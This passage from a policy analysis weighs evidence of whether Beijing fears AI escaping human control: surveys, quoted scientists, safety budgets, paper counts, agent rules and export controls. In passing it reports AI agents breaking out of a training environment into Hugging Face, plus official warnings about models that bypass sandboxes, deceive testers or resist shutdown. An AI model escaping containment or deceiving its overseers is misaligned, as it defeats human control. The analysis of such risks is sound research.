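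TC260's third framework, which followed in September, somewhat supports Sheehan's view. Either concern had grown quickly over the summer or Graylin's contacts didn't know what the drafters were writing. But the framework is voluntary, so it doesn't refute Graylin's point about what regulators enforce.

Graylin's report also shows why experts are unreliable substitutes for officials. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told him the government had not pressured them to stop releasing open-weight models. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin thought the laboratories might not have been told, officials might disagree among themselves, or the plan might be narrower than it sounded. Since even the people who build the models may not know what the government plans to do with them, a professor's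 guess about what the Politburo fears deserves caution.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more people than interviews, but few of the respondents are in China. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, collected in June and July 2024, from researchers who had posted AI papers on an online archive. Asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent.

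Roughly 300 respondents, about 8 per cent of those who named a country, worked in China. If they answered like everyone else, about nine of them put existential risk first. The respondents in China had published in English and were willing to complete a questionnaire in English, so they probably follow foreign debates more closely than most Chinese researchers.

The question also measures priorities rather than beliefs. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will escape human control may still worry most about fake news. AI Impacts, an American research group, asks for probabilities in its surveys. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 round. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 round treated respondents as privileged forecasters and hid their uncertainty. Both kinds of question are useful, because an analyst wants to know whether Chinese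 experts think loss of control is possible and whether it is their main worry.

Later surveys provide little evidence of what government officials believe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. It recruited 272 specialists in AI risk, but only 17 of those who gave a region were in Asia, compared with 91 in North America, and only 12 worked for any government. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development, but a majority in an international sample does not indicate what officials in Beijing or the White House think.

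### The survey of elite Chinese students

Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students in April 2024, about half at Tsinghua University and half at Peking University, which train many of China's future leaders. The students answered through online forums open only to members of each university. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published the results in *Survey*. The table compares some of the students' answers with American polls from 2023 that Corvino and Li cite.

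| Opinion | Chinese students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a pause of at least six months on large AI systems | 35% | 51–61% |
| AI could threaten humanity's survival | 17% | 44% |
| AI will or may well become more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |
| Government should regulate AI | 85% | 70% |

The students seem less worried than the Americans, but the comparison is between students at elite universities and adults of all kinds, so age and education, as well as nationality, may explain the difference. The polls also used different wording. Students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters, but American adults also ranked it last in a similar poll.

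How the students ranked their worries also depended on which question they were asked. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risks concerned the students most, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy. A student can think extinction is unlikely and still consider it one of the worst things AI might do.

Corvino and Li warn that respondents may have given socially acceptable answers. The survey was anonymous, but to be paid, students had to provide their IDs for WeChat, a Chinese app that the state can monitor. On the two most political questions, about regulation and cooperation with the United States, the students' answers matched Beijing's preferences. But more than a quarter of the students chose surveillance, a sensitive subject in China, as their greatest concern. Fear of the authorities evidently didn't silence everyone, although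 some of these students may have been thinking of surveillance by companies.

The survey is more than two years old and took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is not direct evidence about the government. At most, it shows that a Chinese leader who dismissed runaway AI in 2024 would have shared that view with many well-educated young people and could have been sincere.

### Collections of quotations

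Analysts who can't interview officials or experts can still collect their public statements. In 2024, Wasil and Durgin compiled statements by Chinese and American experts and officials, searching first for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence and then adding terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They found that experts in both countries worried about AI escaping human control. But they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so the study could not have shown that most Chinese experts were unconcerned. They also used only public sources and describe their method as subjective.

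Collections of Chinese statements about AI vary with what their compilers looked for. In *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, Fu (2025) gathered doubts of every kind from Chinese economists, scientists and officials. Most concerned wasted investment, exaggerated promises and lost jobs. Existential risk takes up a few sentences, with Yao and Zeng Yi as the main voices. MIRI says its memo compiles statements that demonstrate a Chinese desire to coordinate on AI, so the absence of hostile statements from it is not evidence that they are rare.

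Such collections of quotations can still disprove a sweeping claim. In 2025 the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told Congress that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. A few authentic quotations are enough to show that there was one. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes three senior scientists. The quotations are mostly in Chinese and often come from speeches to Chinese audiences, so Beijing is unlikely to have staged them for foreigners.

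Reading each scientist at length also guards against misleading excerpts:

- Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear.
- Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines that were still rudimentary. He was talking about unreliable neural networks, not systems that resist their operators. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the danger.
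- Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance as fast as capability. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities, which makes his concern more believable.

Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar, gave one of the clearest recent statements in an interview with People's Daily, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026). Xue divided the dangers of AI into misuse, loss of control and damage to society, and called loss of control "the most concerning". He said that it had already begun to emerge, and that people must prevent AI from improving itself without human engineers. When asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger again but didn't answer.

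The interview is full of praise for Xi Jinping and the party, so Xue was plainly observing political limits. But praising Xi didn't require him to rank loss of control above misuse, so the ranking is probably his own. Its appearance in the party's newspaper doesn't make it official policy. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. That may be true of the specialists Tse deals with, but Fu's economists worried about other things.

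### Preference falsification and indirect questions

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views under social or political pressure. A Chinese official might hide a fear of runaway AI to avoid seeming disloyal to the national AI drive, or profess one because Xi has said that AI must remain under human control. Xi's recent statements have made new surveys harder to interpret than the 2024 survey, because respondents now have an approved answer to give. American officials face similar but milder pressure when their president dismisses the danger.

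A list experiment can reveal such concealment. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I used a chatbot this week", and the other sees the same four plus "AI could escape human control". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, never which ones. The estimate is a subtraction:

**share who hold the sensitive view = average count with the longer list − average count with the shorter list**

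A list experiment can estimate how many people believe AI could escape human control without asking anyone to admit it. Respondents are randomly split into two groups and report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Both groups see the same list, except that one group's list also includes the statement that AI could escape human control. If that group agreed with 2.45 statements on average and the other with 2.10, about 35 per cent of respondents would hold the view. If only 17 per cent admitted it when asked directly, the difference would suggest that many people were hiding their belief.

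This anonymity makes the estimates less precise. With 500 students in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. With 30 officials in each group, it would be about 50 points, which makes the method useless for the people whose beliefs matter most. Corvino and Li asked their questions directly, as did O'Donovan and colleagues, so neither survey can show how much respondents concealed.

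An endorsement experiment tests for deference to the party leadership. Researchers ask everyone about the same proposal, such as a mandatory halt when a model resists shutdown, but tell half of them that the leadership supports it. If support is much higher in that half, much of the agreement reflects loyalty rather than fear of AI. Interviewers may learn more from officials by asking what their colleagues think, since describing a colleague's anxiety is safer than admitting one's own.

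## Public spending and research output on AI safety

A government that acts on a fear of runaway AI usually has to spend money, even if its officials hide that fear from interviewers. Money for learning to contain AI can't also go to chips, schools or tanks, and finance ministries are reluctant to pay for gestures. A budget therefore looks like what Robert Jervis called an index, meaning evidence that observers trust because it seems hard to fake.

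### Why budgets mislead

Safety research is cheap by the standards of a state. Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year, less than the price of one modern fighter aircraft. A government with no fear of AI might pay that much to look responsible or to learn what other countries' experts know. A small budget does not necessarily mean a government is unafraid, because it may have too few qualified researchers to spend more on.

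Many projects with "safety" in their names have little to do with loss of control. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the Chinese authorities had started building a set of tests for AI models to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. An analyst who included the project's cost in China's spending on loss of control would be counting work on privacy and reliability.

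The priorities that TC260 published in April 2026 are just as mixed. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that they include agent safety and "AI safety guardrails", which could help contain a runaway system, but also data security, personal information and services that imitate human personalities. Money for technical standards may also pay for censorship. *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites a study that found political requirements were increasingly part of China's standards for generative AI.

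Some government spending on AI safety never appears in a civilian budget. If the PLA or the Pentagon paid for a secret exercise in shutting down a rogue AI agent, that would be good evidence of concern, but outsiders wouldn't see it. Companies also pay for safety research, but their spending reflects what their managers believe or their customers want.

### A usable measure

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by calculating a share:

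**loss-of-control share = public money for loss-of-control work ÷ public spending on AI**

Loss-of-control work includes research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, and equipment and exercises for regaining control. It excludes content filtering, data protection and ordinary reliability. Some projects serve several purposes, so the analyst should calculate a low estimate of the share without them and a high estimate with them.

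The trend in loss-of-control spending as a share of public spending on AI is more useful than the trend in the amount, because almost everything connected with AI is growing. Suppose Verania raises its loss-of-control spending from 10 million to 20 million crowns while its public spending on AI rises from 1 billion to 4 billion. Veranian diplomats can truthfully say they have doubled the budget, even though the share has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

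Safety's share of public AI spending can fall even if a government hasn't lost interest. Computing centres cost far more than researchers, so one large construction project can reduce the share in a year when every safety laboratory gets all the money it asked for. Comparing a government's share with its rival's is riskier than comparing it with the same government's share in earlier years. Where private companies build most of the computing centres, public spending on AI is lower, so the same safety budget makes up a larger share of it.

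### China's public money

The National Natural Science Foundation of China is the country's main funder of basic research. In August 2026 it announced that it would fund more than 69,560 projects that year, about 31 per cent more than in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). The announcement, as Yicai reported it, covers all the sciences and gives the number of projects but not the amount of funding. It doesn't show how many concern AI safety.

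The foundation funded 31 per cent more projects overall in 2026, so if its AI safety projects grew by the same percentage, the subject only kept its share. Much of the overall increase came from a programme for early-career researchers, which grew by 50 per cent. More young scientists with grants will probably produce more papers on AI safety, even if nobody in Beijing has made a decision about AI.

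State laboratories present the opposite difficulty, since an analyst can identify them but not easily separate their safety work from their other work. *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 ChinaTalk essay by Nick Corvino, a co-author of the survey of elite Chinese students, points out that none of China's largest AI safety institutions focuses mainly on safety. CAICT has a much broader mission, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models to be more capable.

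The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to being an exception. It has a dedicated safety programme and released a safety platform called Shu'an in 2026, but it also develops the InternLM models. Counting its whole budget as safety spending would greatly exaggerate Chinese concern, though excluding the laboratory entirely would leave out some of the country's most relevant work.

CnAISDA has no budget, but the state still spends money on the people involved. ChinaTalk describes the association as a network of people whom Tsinghua University, CAICT and other institutions already employed, so those institutions pay them. Beijing would have paid most of those salaries without CnAISDA, so they are poor evidence that it gave anything up.

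Private donors do little to fill the gap. Corvino writes that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cautions that the available figures don't show how much independent groups receive. The nearest category in China's charity statistics is scientific research, which received 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, about 10 per cent of all donations. That category covers every science and doesn't show how much went to AI safety.

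Chinese law discourages this kind of giving for reasons unrelated to AI. The Charity Law of 2016 places charities under government supervision, and a second law from that year requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese non-profits got 80–90 per cent of their money from abroad before the second law and about the same share from domestic sources a few years after it. Corvino thinks Beijing would be unlikely to allow large foreign donations for AI safety even if it fully accepted the case for worrying about AI. If Beijing refused such money, that would therefore be almost no evidence of insincerity.

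China's shortage of private money does make its public budget more revealing. In the United States, an official can assume that charities will pay for unfashionable research. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* credits the start of essentially the whole Western field of AI safety to America's non-profit sector, where a few researchers can persuade one rich patron to support an unpopular idea for a decade. Chinese officials can't count on such patrons, so if they feared losing control of AI, they would have a stronger reason to fund the work themselves. A very low Chinese share would therefore count against their sincerity more than the same share would in Washington.

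### American and British money

Corvino estimates that Western donors give $250–600 million a year to AI safety. For the 2024 financial year, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), the American government's own testing centre. The donors' estimated total is 25 to 60 times that limit, so a Chinese analyst who mistook it for American public spending would badly overestimate Washington's concern.

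The National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million in grants for safe AI in 2023. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a private charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. The grants were for work on the safety of systems that learn from data, which covers reliability at least as much as loss of control.

Defence research is harder to classify. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called GARD to protect machine-learning systems from inputs designed to fool them. A broad definition of AI safety would include this work under robustness. But its purpose was to stop an enemy from deceiving American systems, and the Pentagon would want that just as much if it had no fear of losing control of AI.

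The congressional and science foundation figures both date from the Biden administration, so they don't indicate what Donald Trump's government believes. They do show how little an American government could spend while its officials were warning that AI might escape human control. Joe Biden's team raised the subject with Chinese diplomats in Geneva in May 2024, two months after Congress passed the institute's $10 million budget for that year. A Chinese official who judged the American delegation by that budget could reasonably have doubted that it was worried.

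Britain is a useful benchmark because its government set up a well-funded institute early, even though the country was not leading in building frontier AI. The institute's £50 million a year was roughly six times what Congress allowed the American institute, at 2024 exchange rates. China's economy is about five times the size of Britain's, so a proportional Chinese effort would cost about £250 million a year.

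The British figure covers a whole institute, which also tests whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. A minister who thought runaway AI was far-fetched would still have good reasons to pay for those tests. British spending on loss of control is lower than the institute's total budget, and an analyst should make the same adjustment for any Chinese institute before comparing the two.

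| Funder or recipient | Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | 2026 | More than 69,560 projects | All sciences |
| CnAISDA | 2026 | No budget of its own | Members' employers pay their salaries |
| US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | 2024 | Up to $10 million | The whole institute |
| US National Science Foundation | 2023 | $10.9 million | Grants for safe AI, partly from private donors |
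| British institute | At its start | £50 million a year | The whole institute, including tests for misuse |
| Western donors | 2026 estimate | $250–600 million a year | All AI safety philanthropy |

None of these figures shows what share of public AI spending addresses loss of control. Most don't separate loss of control from other dangers, and none comes with a matching total for public AI spending.

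### Concordia's paper counts

Outsiders can count published papers more easily than spending. Concordia AI has the best-known count for China. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of 6 papers a month on frontier AI safety over seven months in 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following six. EconoTimes gives the later figures, from Concordia's July 2026 report.

| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers a month | Type of figure |
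|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 | Average |
| Following six months | Nearly 15 | Average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The last figure is almost four times the early 2024 average and about 58 per cent higher than the June 2025 figure. Single months are less reliable than averages because researchers often hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines, but a deadline is unlikely to explain a rise this large.

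Concordia's rules for including papers may explain more of the growth. For the 2024 report, it counted only papers on frontier models, meaning mainly large models and AI for scientific research, and acknowledged that this left out many relevant papers on smaller models. A Chinese professor who had studied deception in small models for years and then switched to large ones would have raised Concordia's count without being any more worried than before. Many AI researchers have made that switch since ChatGPT appeared, which probably accounts for some of the growth.

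The number of research groups also depends on the criteria for counting them. Concordia listed 13 key groups in October 2023 but only 11 the following spring, even though the number of papers had more than doubled, because it had tightened its criteria to require each group to have a senior researcher with at least three frontier safety papers. By July 2026 it listed 28. If the threshold was still three papers, some of this increase occurred simply because researchers were publishing more, which brings more groups up to a fixed threshold.

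Concordia also counted papers as Chinese if they had a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors. Its 2024 list of key groups includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, whose relevant researchers were in the United States. Including both groups is reasonable in a study of Chinese science, but their papers are little evidence of what the Chinese government believes. Any comparison of countries' shares of papers has the same problem, because a paper with authors in Beijing and Boston could count for either country, for both, or for half of each.

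### How much the definition matters

A keyword search would give very different totals. Searching Chinese titles for *anquan* would bring in papers on data leaks and network security. In English, "safety" would add papers on self-driving cars, and "alignment" would add papers on matching images with captions or comparing strands of DNA. A search for "loss of control" would miss a paper on how to supervise a stronger model if the paper didn't contain that phrase.

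Concordia's count of AI safety research excluded autonomous weapons, data security and the protection of models from theft, but in 2024 it still included work on watermarks, faked images, cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Its totals therefore measure something much broader than concern that AI could escape human control.

*The State of AI Safety in China* describes about 24 papers or research projects as notable. Four concern content: two on watermarks, one on detecting faked images, and one on FLAMES, a benchmark that tests models for harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. Another 11 deal mainly with attacks, misuse, the safe use of software tools, or "unlearning", which means removing knowledge from a trained model.

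Nine papers remain. They cover aligning models with human values, understanding how models work, or testing them for dangerous tendencies. Only two address loss of control directly. A Peking University paper studies weak-to-strong correction, in which a weaker model corrects a stronger one. Tianjin University's OpenEval tests models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness", among other things. The table shows how the count shrinks under each definition.

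| What the analyst counts | Papers | Share of the 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 24 | 100% |
| Everything except content safety | 20 | 83% |
| Only alignment, understanding and dangerous tendencies | 9 | 38% |
| Only direct work on loss of control | 2 | 8% |

Removing content safety reduces the count by only a sixth, because Concordia had already left out most of that work. Excluding misuse and attacks reduces it far more. Content safety would probably be a much larger share of a total based on the word *anquan*.

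The classification is debatable. Unlearning could remove a dangerous ability from a model that might escape, and one of the papers about scientific misuse also covers the risks of AI agents working in laboratories. Moving the three unlearning papers and that one into the third row would raise that row's count from 9 papers to 13, or 54 per cent. Concordia chose these papers because they were notable, so they may not represent the rest.

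If the British institute divided its £50 million in these proportions, about £42 million would go to work other than content safety, and only about £4 million to direct work on loss of control. The real division is certainly different, but an official could truthfully describe either sum as spending on AI safety.

### Whose interest the papers show

Twenty of the 28 groups in Concordia's 2026 report are at universities, where professors largely choose their own subjects. They may pick AI safety because it worries them, because foreign conferences accept papers on it, or because a student proposed it. The science foundation has more influence, since it approved only about 12 per cent of applications to its largest programme in 2025. But other scientists usually judge these applications, and they look for good research rather than applying the Politburo's views on AI.

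The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers, is closer to the state. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, which gives the laboratory's findings a route into official standards. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China #26*. His role is better evidence of government interest than another university paper would be, although the group's vice-chairs come from bodies that also deal with many other dangers, such as the national cyber emergency centre and a police research institute.

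The growth in papers shows that Beijing permits the research. If it saw talk of runaway AI as a foreign plot to hold China back, it could discourage universities from studying the subject, and the number of papers would probably stop rising. But a government might also permit the research because it doesn't care about the subject. Suppose 90 per cent of sincere governments and 80 per cent of insincere ones would see growth like China's. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which raises a starting probability of sincerity of 40 per cent to 43 per cent.

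More papers don't necessarily make models easier to control. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran a report on frontier models under a headline saying that safeguards against misuse were improving while "Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". A government that funded safety research for its results would want to know why loss-of-control safety wasn't improving too.

Career prospects may show better than papers whether the state wants AI safety research to continue. Corvino met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but found few places to do it, and he describes worrying about AI in China as "more of a hobby" than a career. A government that expected to need these specialists could create permanent jobs for them at modest expense.

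An analyst can also trace papers back to public money, because authors usually name the grants that supported their work. If many papers on resistance to shutdown were funded by the same state programme, the analyst could look for its original call for proposals. A call that set aside money for research on regaining control of AI before any foreign reporter took an interest would be much better evidence of official concern than the papers themselves.

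Beijing could go further by guaranteeing funding for AI safety research. Chinese experts were already discussing minimum levels in early 2024, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. A binding minimum would be an installment cost, in Quek's terms, but it would be strong evidence only if the rule excluded content filtering and ordinary reliability work. Otherwise, ministries could meet it by relabelling existing spending.

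## Domestic regulation and the treatment of AI developers

A rule is evidence that a government fears losing control of AI only if it addresses that danger, binds the companies that could cause it, and requires the state to give up something it wants, such as growth or a lead over a rival. A government without that fear could easily make a rule that lacks any one of these features. China has had binding AI rules since 2022, but most of them would do little to keep an AI system under control.

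No measure in the table clearly has all three.

| Measure | Targets loss of control? | Binding? | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: content rules and model registration | No | Yes | Some delay to new products |
| China: emergency response guidelines, 2025 | No | No | Little |
| China: CAICT's safety benchmark, 2026 | Partly | No | Little |
| China: policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Partly | Only in some sectors | Little |
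| China: mandatory agent safety standard | Probably in part | Yes, once issued | Depends on the text |
| China: AI export controls, October 2026 | Barely | Only registration so far | Possibly large |
| United States: executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Partly | Yes, but mainly a duty to report | Little |
| United States: White House accord, September 2026 | Partly | No | Little |

### Content rules and registration

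Chinese companies take the CAC's content rules seriously because the CAC enforces them. Singer and Sheehan report that companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, and that its inspectors concentrated on how models answered politically sensitive questions. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, according to Outlook India. Beijing accepted this delay even though its companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. But the rules are evidence that Beijing fears what chatbots might tell people, not that it fears AI escaping human control.

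The CAC could use the same system against runaway AI, for example by refusing to register a model that resisted shutdown. But the rules apply to companies that provide AI services, and exempt research and the release of open-source models, according to an article by Chinese legal and industry experts that AI Safety in China summarises. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and evaluations, a stage the rules don't cover.

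Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the drafting of one proposal for a Chinese AI law, has described the same weakness. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) cites an interview in which Zhang said that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models, where testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Regulators mainly rely on researchers to behave ethically and report problems in time.

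Ethics rules from April 2026 do cover research. The industry ministry and nine other bodies ordered universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they start. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that the ministry dropped a phrase from the draft that would have required committees only "where conditions permit". If a committee stopped a project because the resulting system might escape, that would be good evidence of concern. But an institution can review its own projects, and much depends on standards that CAICT and others have yet to write.

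Beijing has been slower to address the danger of losing control of AI in legislation. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article on AI that gave developers no new duties. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a law that would require developers to take measures against catastrophes caused by technical loss of control, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants faster progress on AI legislation, but state media published two articles in April 2026 that argued against a single national AI law.

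### The policy on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and Outlook India reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. But Sinocism's translation presents those abilities as an aim for research and development, under the heading of improving toolchains, and a developer could hardly break the law by failing to meet such an aim.

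Under the policy, agents in high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing requirements and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. The regulators sort agents by where people use them. A government worried about escape would also sort them by what they can do, because a very capable agent could escape from an ordinary software company.

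"Operational loss of control" is also vague. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official mentions loss of control over agents' behaviour alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. This context suggests an agent that malfunctions or exceeds its permissions, which is closer to the weaker sense of *shikong* than to a system nobody can stop. The phrase is still some evidence that regulators have this kind of danger in mind, since they would not need it for censorship.

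Chinese officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which could be much better evidence. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says it would be the first in the world. Its contents are uncertain, but TC260 published a 90-page report on agents in spring 2026 that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are everyday ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. According to AI Safety in China, the report's recommendations to limit agents' autonomy and provide ways to intervene in a running system reflect some concern about human control.

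In September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (closed test environments) and attack real systems outside. If the drafters share that worry, the standard should require developers to prove they can stop an agent that is trying to keep running, and it should apply to tests inside the laboratory. A standard that covered only permissions, data and labelling would suggest that Wang's warning had little influence.

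Chinese officials' response to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, shows that they usually worry about ordinary security. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database in February, and the national cyber emergency centre warned in March about hidden instructions on web pages, malicious plug-ins and agents that misread what their users want. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that warned of misinformation. Officials had good reason to worry about security, since a national database recorded 111 OpenClaw vulnerabilities in two weeks of April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*.

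These warnings were mostly advice to users and companies. Limits on OpenClaw inside state bodies would have more force, but they would be weak evidence of a fear that AI could escape human control, because any government would want to keep an insecure program away from its files. In a guide that CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, the CAC already tells government offices not to adopt AI models carelessly, but it also encourages them to use AI for paperwork and surveillance.

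### Emergency plans and CAICT's tests

In September 2025 TC260 published practice guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and rank incidents on four levels of severity. The highest level includes incidents such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines do not mention loss of control, even though TC260 had published a framework with a principle on preventing it that same month.

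The guidelines advise companies to form response teams, hold drills, suspend a dangerous service and notify regulators. These measures would still be useful if an AI agent escaped, so a government that feared runaway AI would want them. A government worried about viral deepfakes would want them too, and the examples in the guidelines suggest that the drafters had that kind of incident in mind.

CAICT's tests address loss of control more directly. In February 2026 it released a new version of its safety benchmark, with a "frontier safety" category that covers models' self-awareness, deception and loss of control, as well as misuse. Its published work had narrowed in 2025, though less than it first appeared, and the new version reversed this. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, had thought that CAICT was testing mainly for hallucination, but later found that it had also assessed 15 coding models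 in July 2025 and rated two of them high-risk.

CAICT's benchmark includes loss of control, but that doesn't mean anyone has tested for it. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the categories, and *AI Safety in China #26* found no date for the rest. Companies choose whether to register for the tests, and CAICT usually leaves their names out of the results, so a company whose model deceived its testers would risk little. The benchmark shows that a state-backed institution knows what to look for, but the CAC refusing to register models that failed would be better evidence of official concern.

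### The drive to spread AI

Beijing's most ambitious AI policy pushes companies to use more AI. *Opinions of the State Council* (2025) sets out an "AI+" programme for nearly every part of the economy, with targets of more than 70 per cent uptake for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The May policy on agents carries out this programme and supports 19 uses for agents, including manufacturing and control of financial risk.

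This is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. A government could sincerely fear the most advanced systems and still want ordinary ones everywhere, because a hospital that uses an existing model to write reports adds little to the danger that a future model will escape. Agents are a harder case, because a runaway system could do more damage in an economy that had already given software control of its factories and payments. A worried government would at least want the safeguards in place before 2027, so the timing of the mandatory standard matters.

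### Open-weight models

Chinese companies continue to release many of their best models as open weights, even though nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and the State Council's programme encourages open-source AI. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have argued that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track where they go. They don't think regulation is urgent yet, but they want a permanent centre for assessing risks because a jump in capability could quickly make it urgent.

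Some people sincerely defend open release on safety grounds. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the intrusion because more restricted American models had proved less helpful. China also has commercial reasons to allow open release, since it attracts foreign users to companies that have fewer chips than their American rivals. Beijing's tolerance is therefore evidence that it either doesn't consider today's models uncontrollable or thinks the business is worth the risk. It is weak evidence of what Beijing would do with a model that its own testers found dangerous.

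### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A ministry spokesperson said the aim was partly to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export a large model's core technology if the model had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

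The controls could hurt China considerably, because they might discourage the foreign customers its companies have worked to attract. But they do not target loss of control. A Chinese company could still train a model of any size and use it at home, where it could escape just as easily. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, foreigners could still use covered models through websites and apps. The same list covers solar-panel production and gene therapy, which suggests that the ministries mainly want to protect industries in which China is strong.

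ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. It notes that no released Chinese model is thought to have passed the computing threshold, while four exceed two trillion parameters. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so companies have a reason to release large models before the rules become final. A government that mainly feared irreversible release would not want to create that incentive.

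One item seems to contradict this reading. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes a proposed ban on exporting AI that is good at writing malicious code, escaping sandboxes and replicating itself. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same item as technology that can generate malicious code, avoid detection and attack critical infrastructure. Computer viruses have escaped sandboxes and copied themselves for decades, so the drafters probably had in mind a weapon used by people. Even if they meant AI that could escape human control, the ban would only keep such a system inside China.

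As of 20 November the controls were still a draft, but exporters already had to register transfers of the listed technologies. Open-source releases may qualify for automatic licences. If officials instead began refusing licences for open-weight models that had resisted shutdown in tests, the controls would be much better evidence of concern about losing control of AI.

### Singer and Sheehan's rival explanation

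Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control over AI when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind, an explanation that doesn't depend on a fear of runaway AI. From 2017 to early 2020 it wanted to catch up and regulated very little. By 2021 Chinese companies dominated facial recognition and the economy had rebounded, so the party felt able to punish technology companies and regulate their algorithms. Then ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, during a slump, and the CAC softened its draft rules on generative AI. The original draft had required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed.

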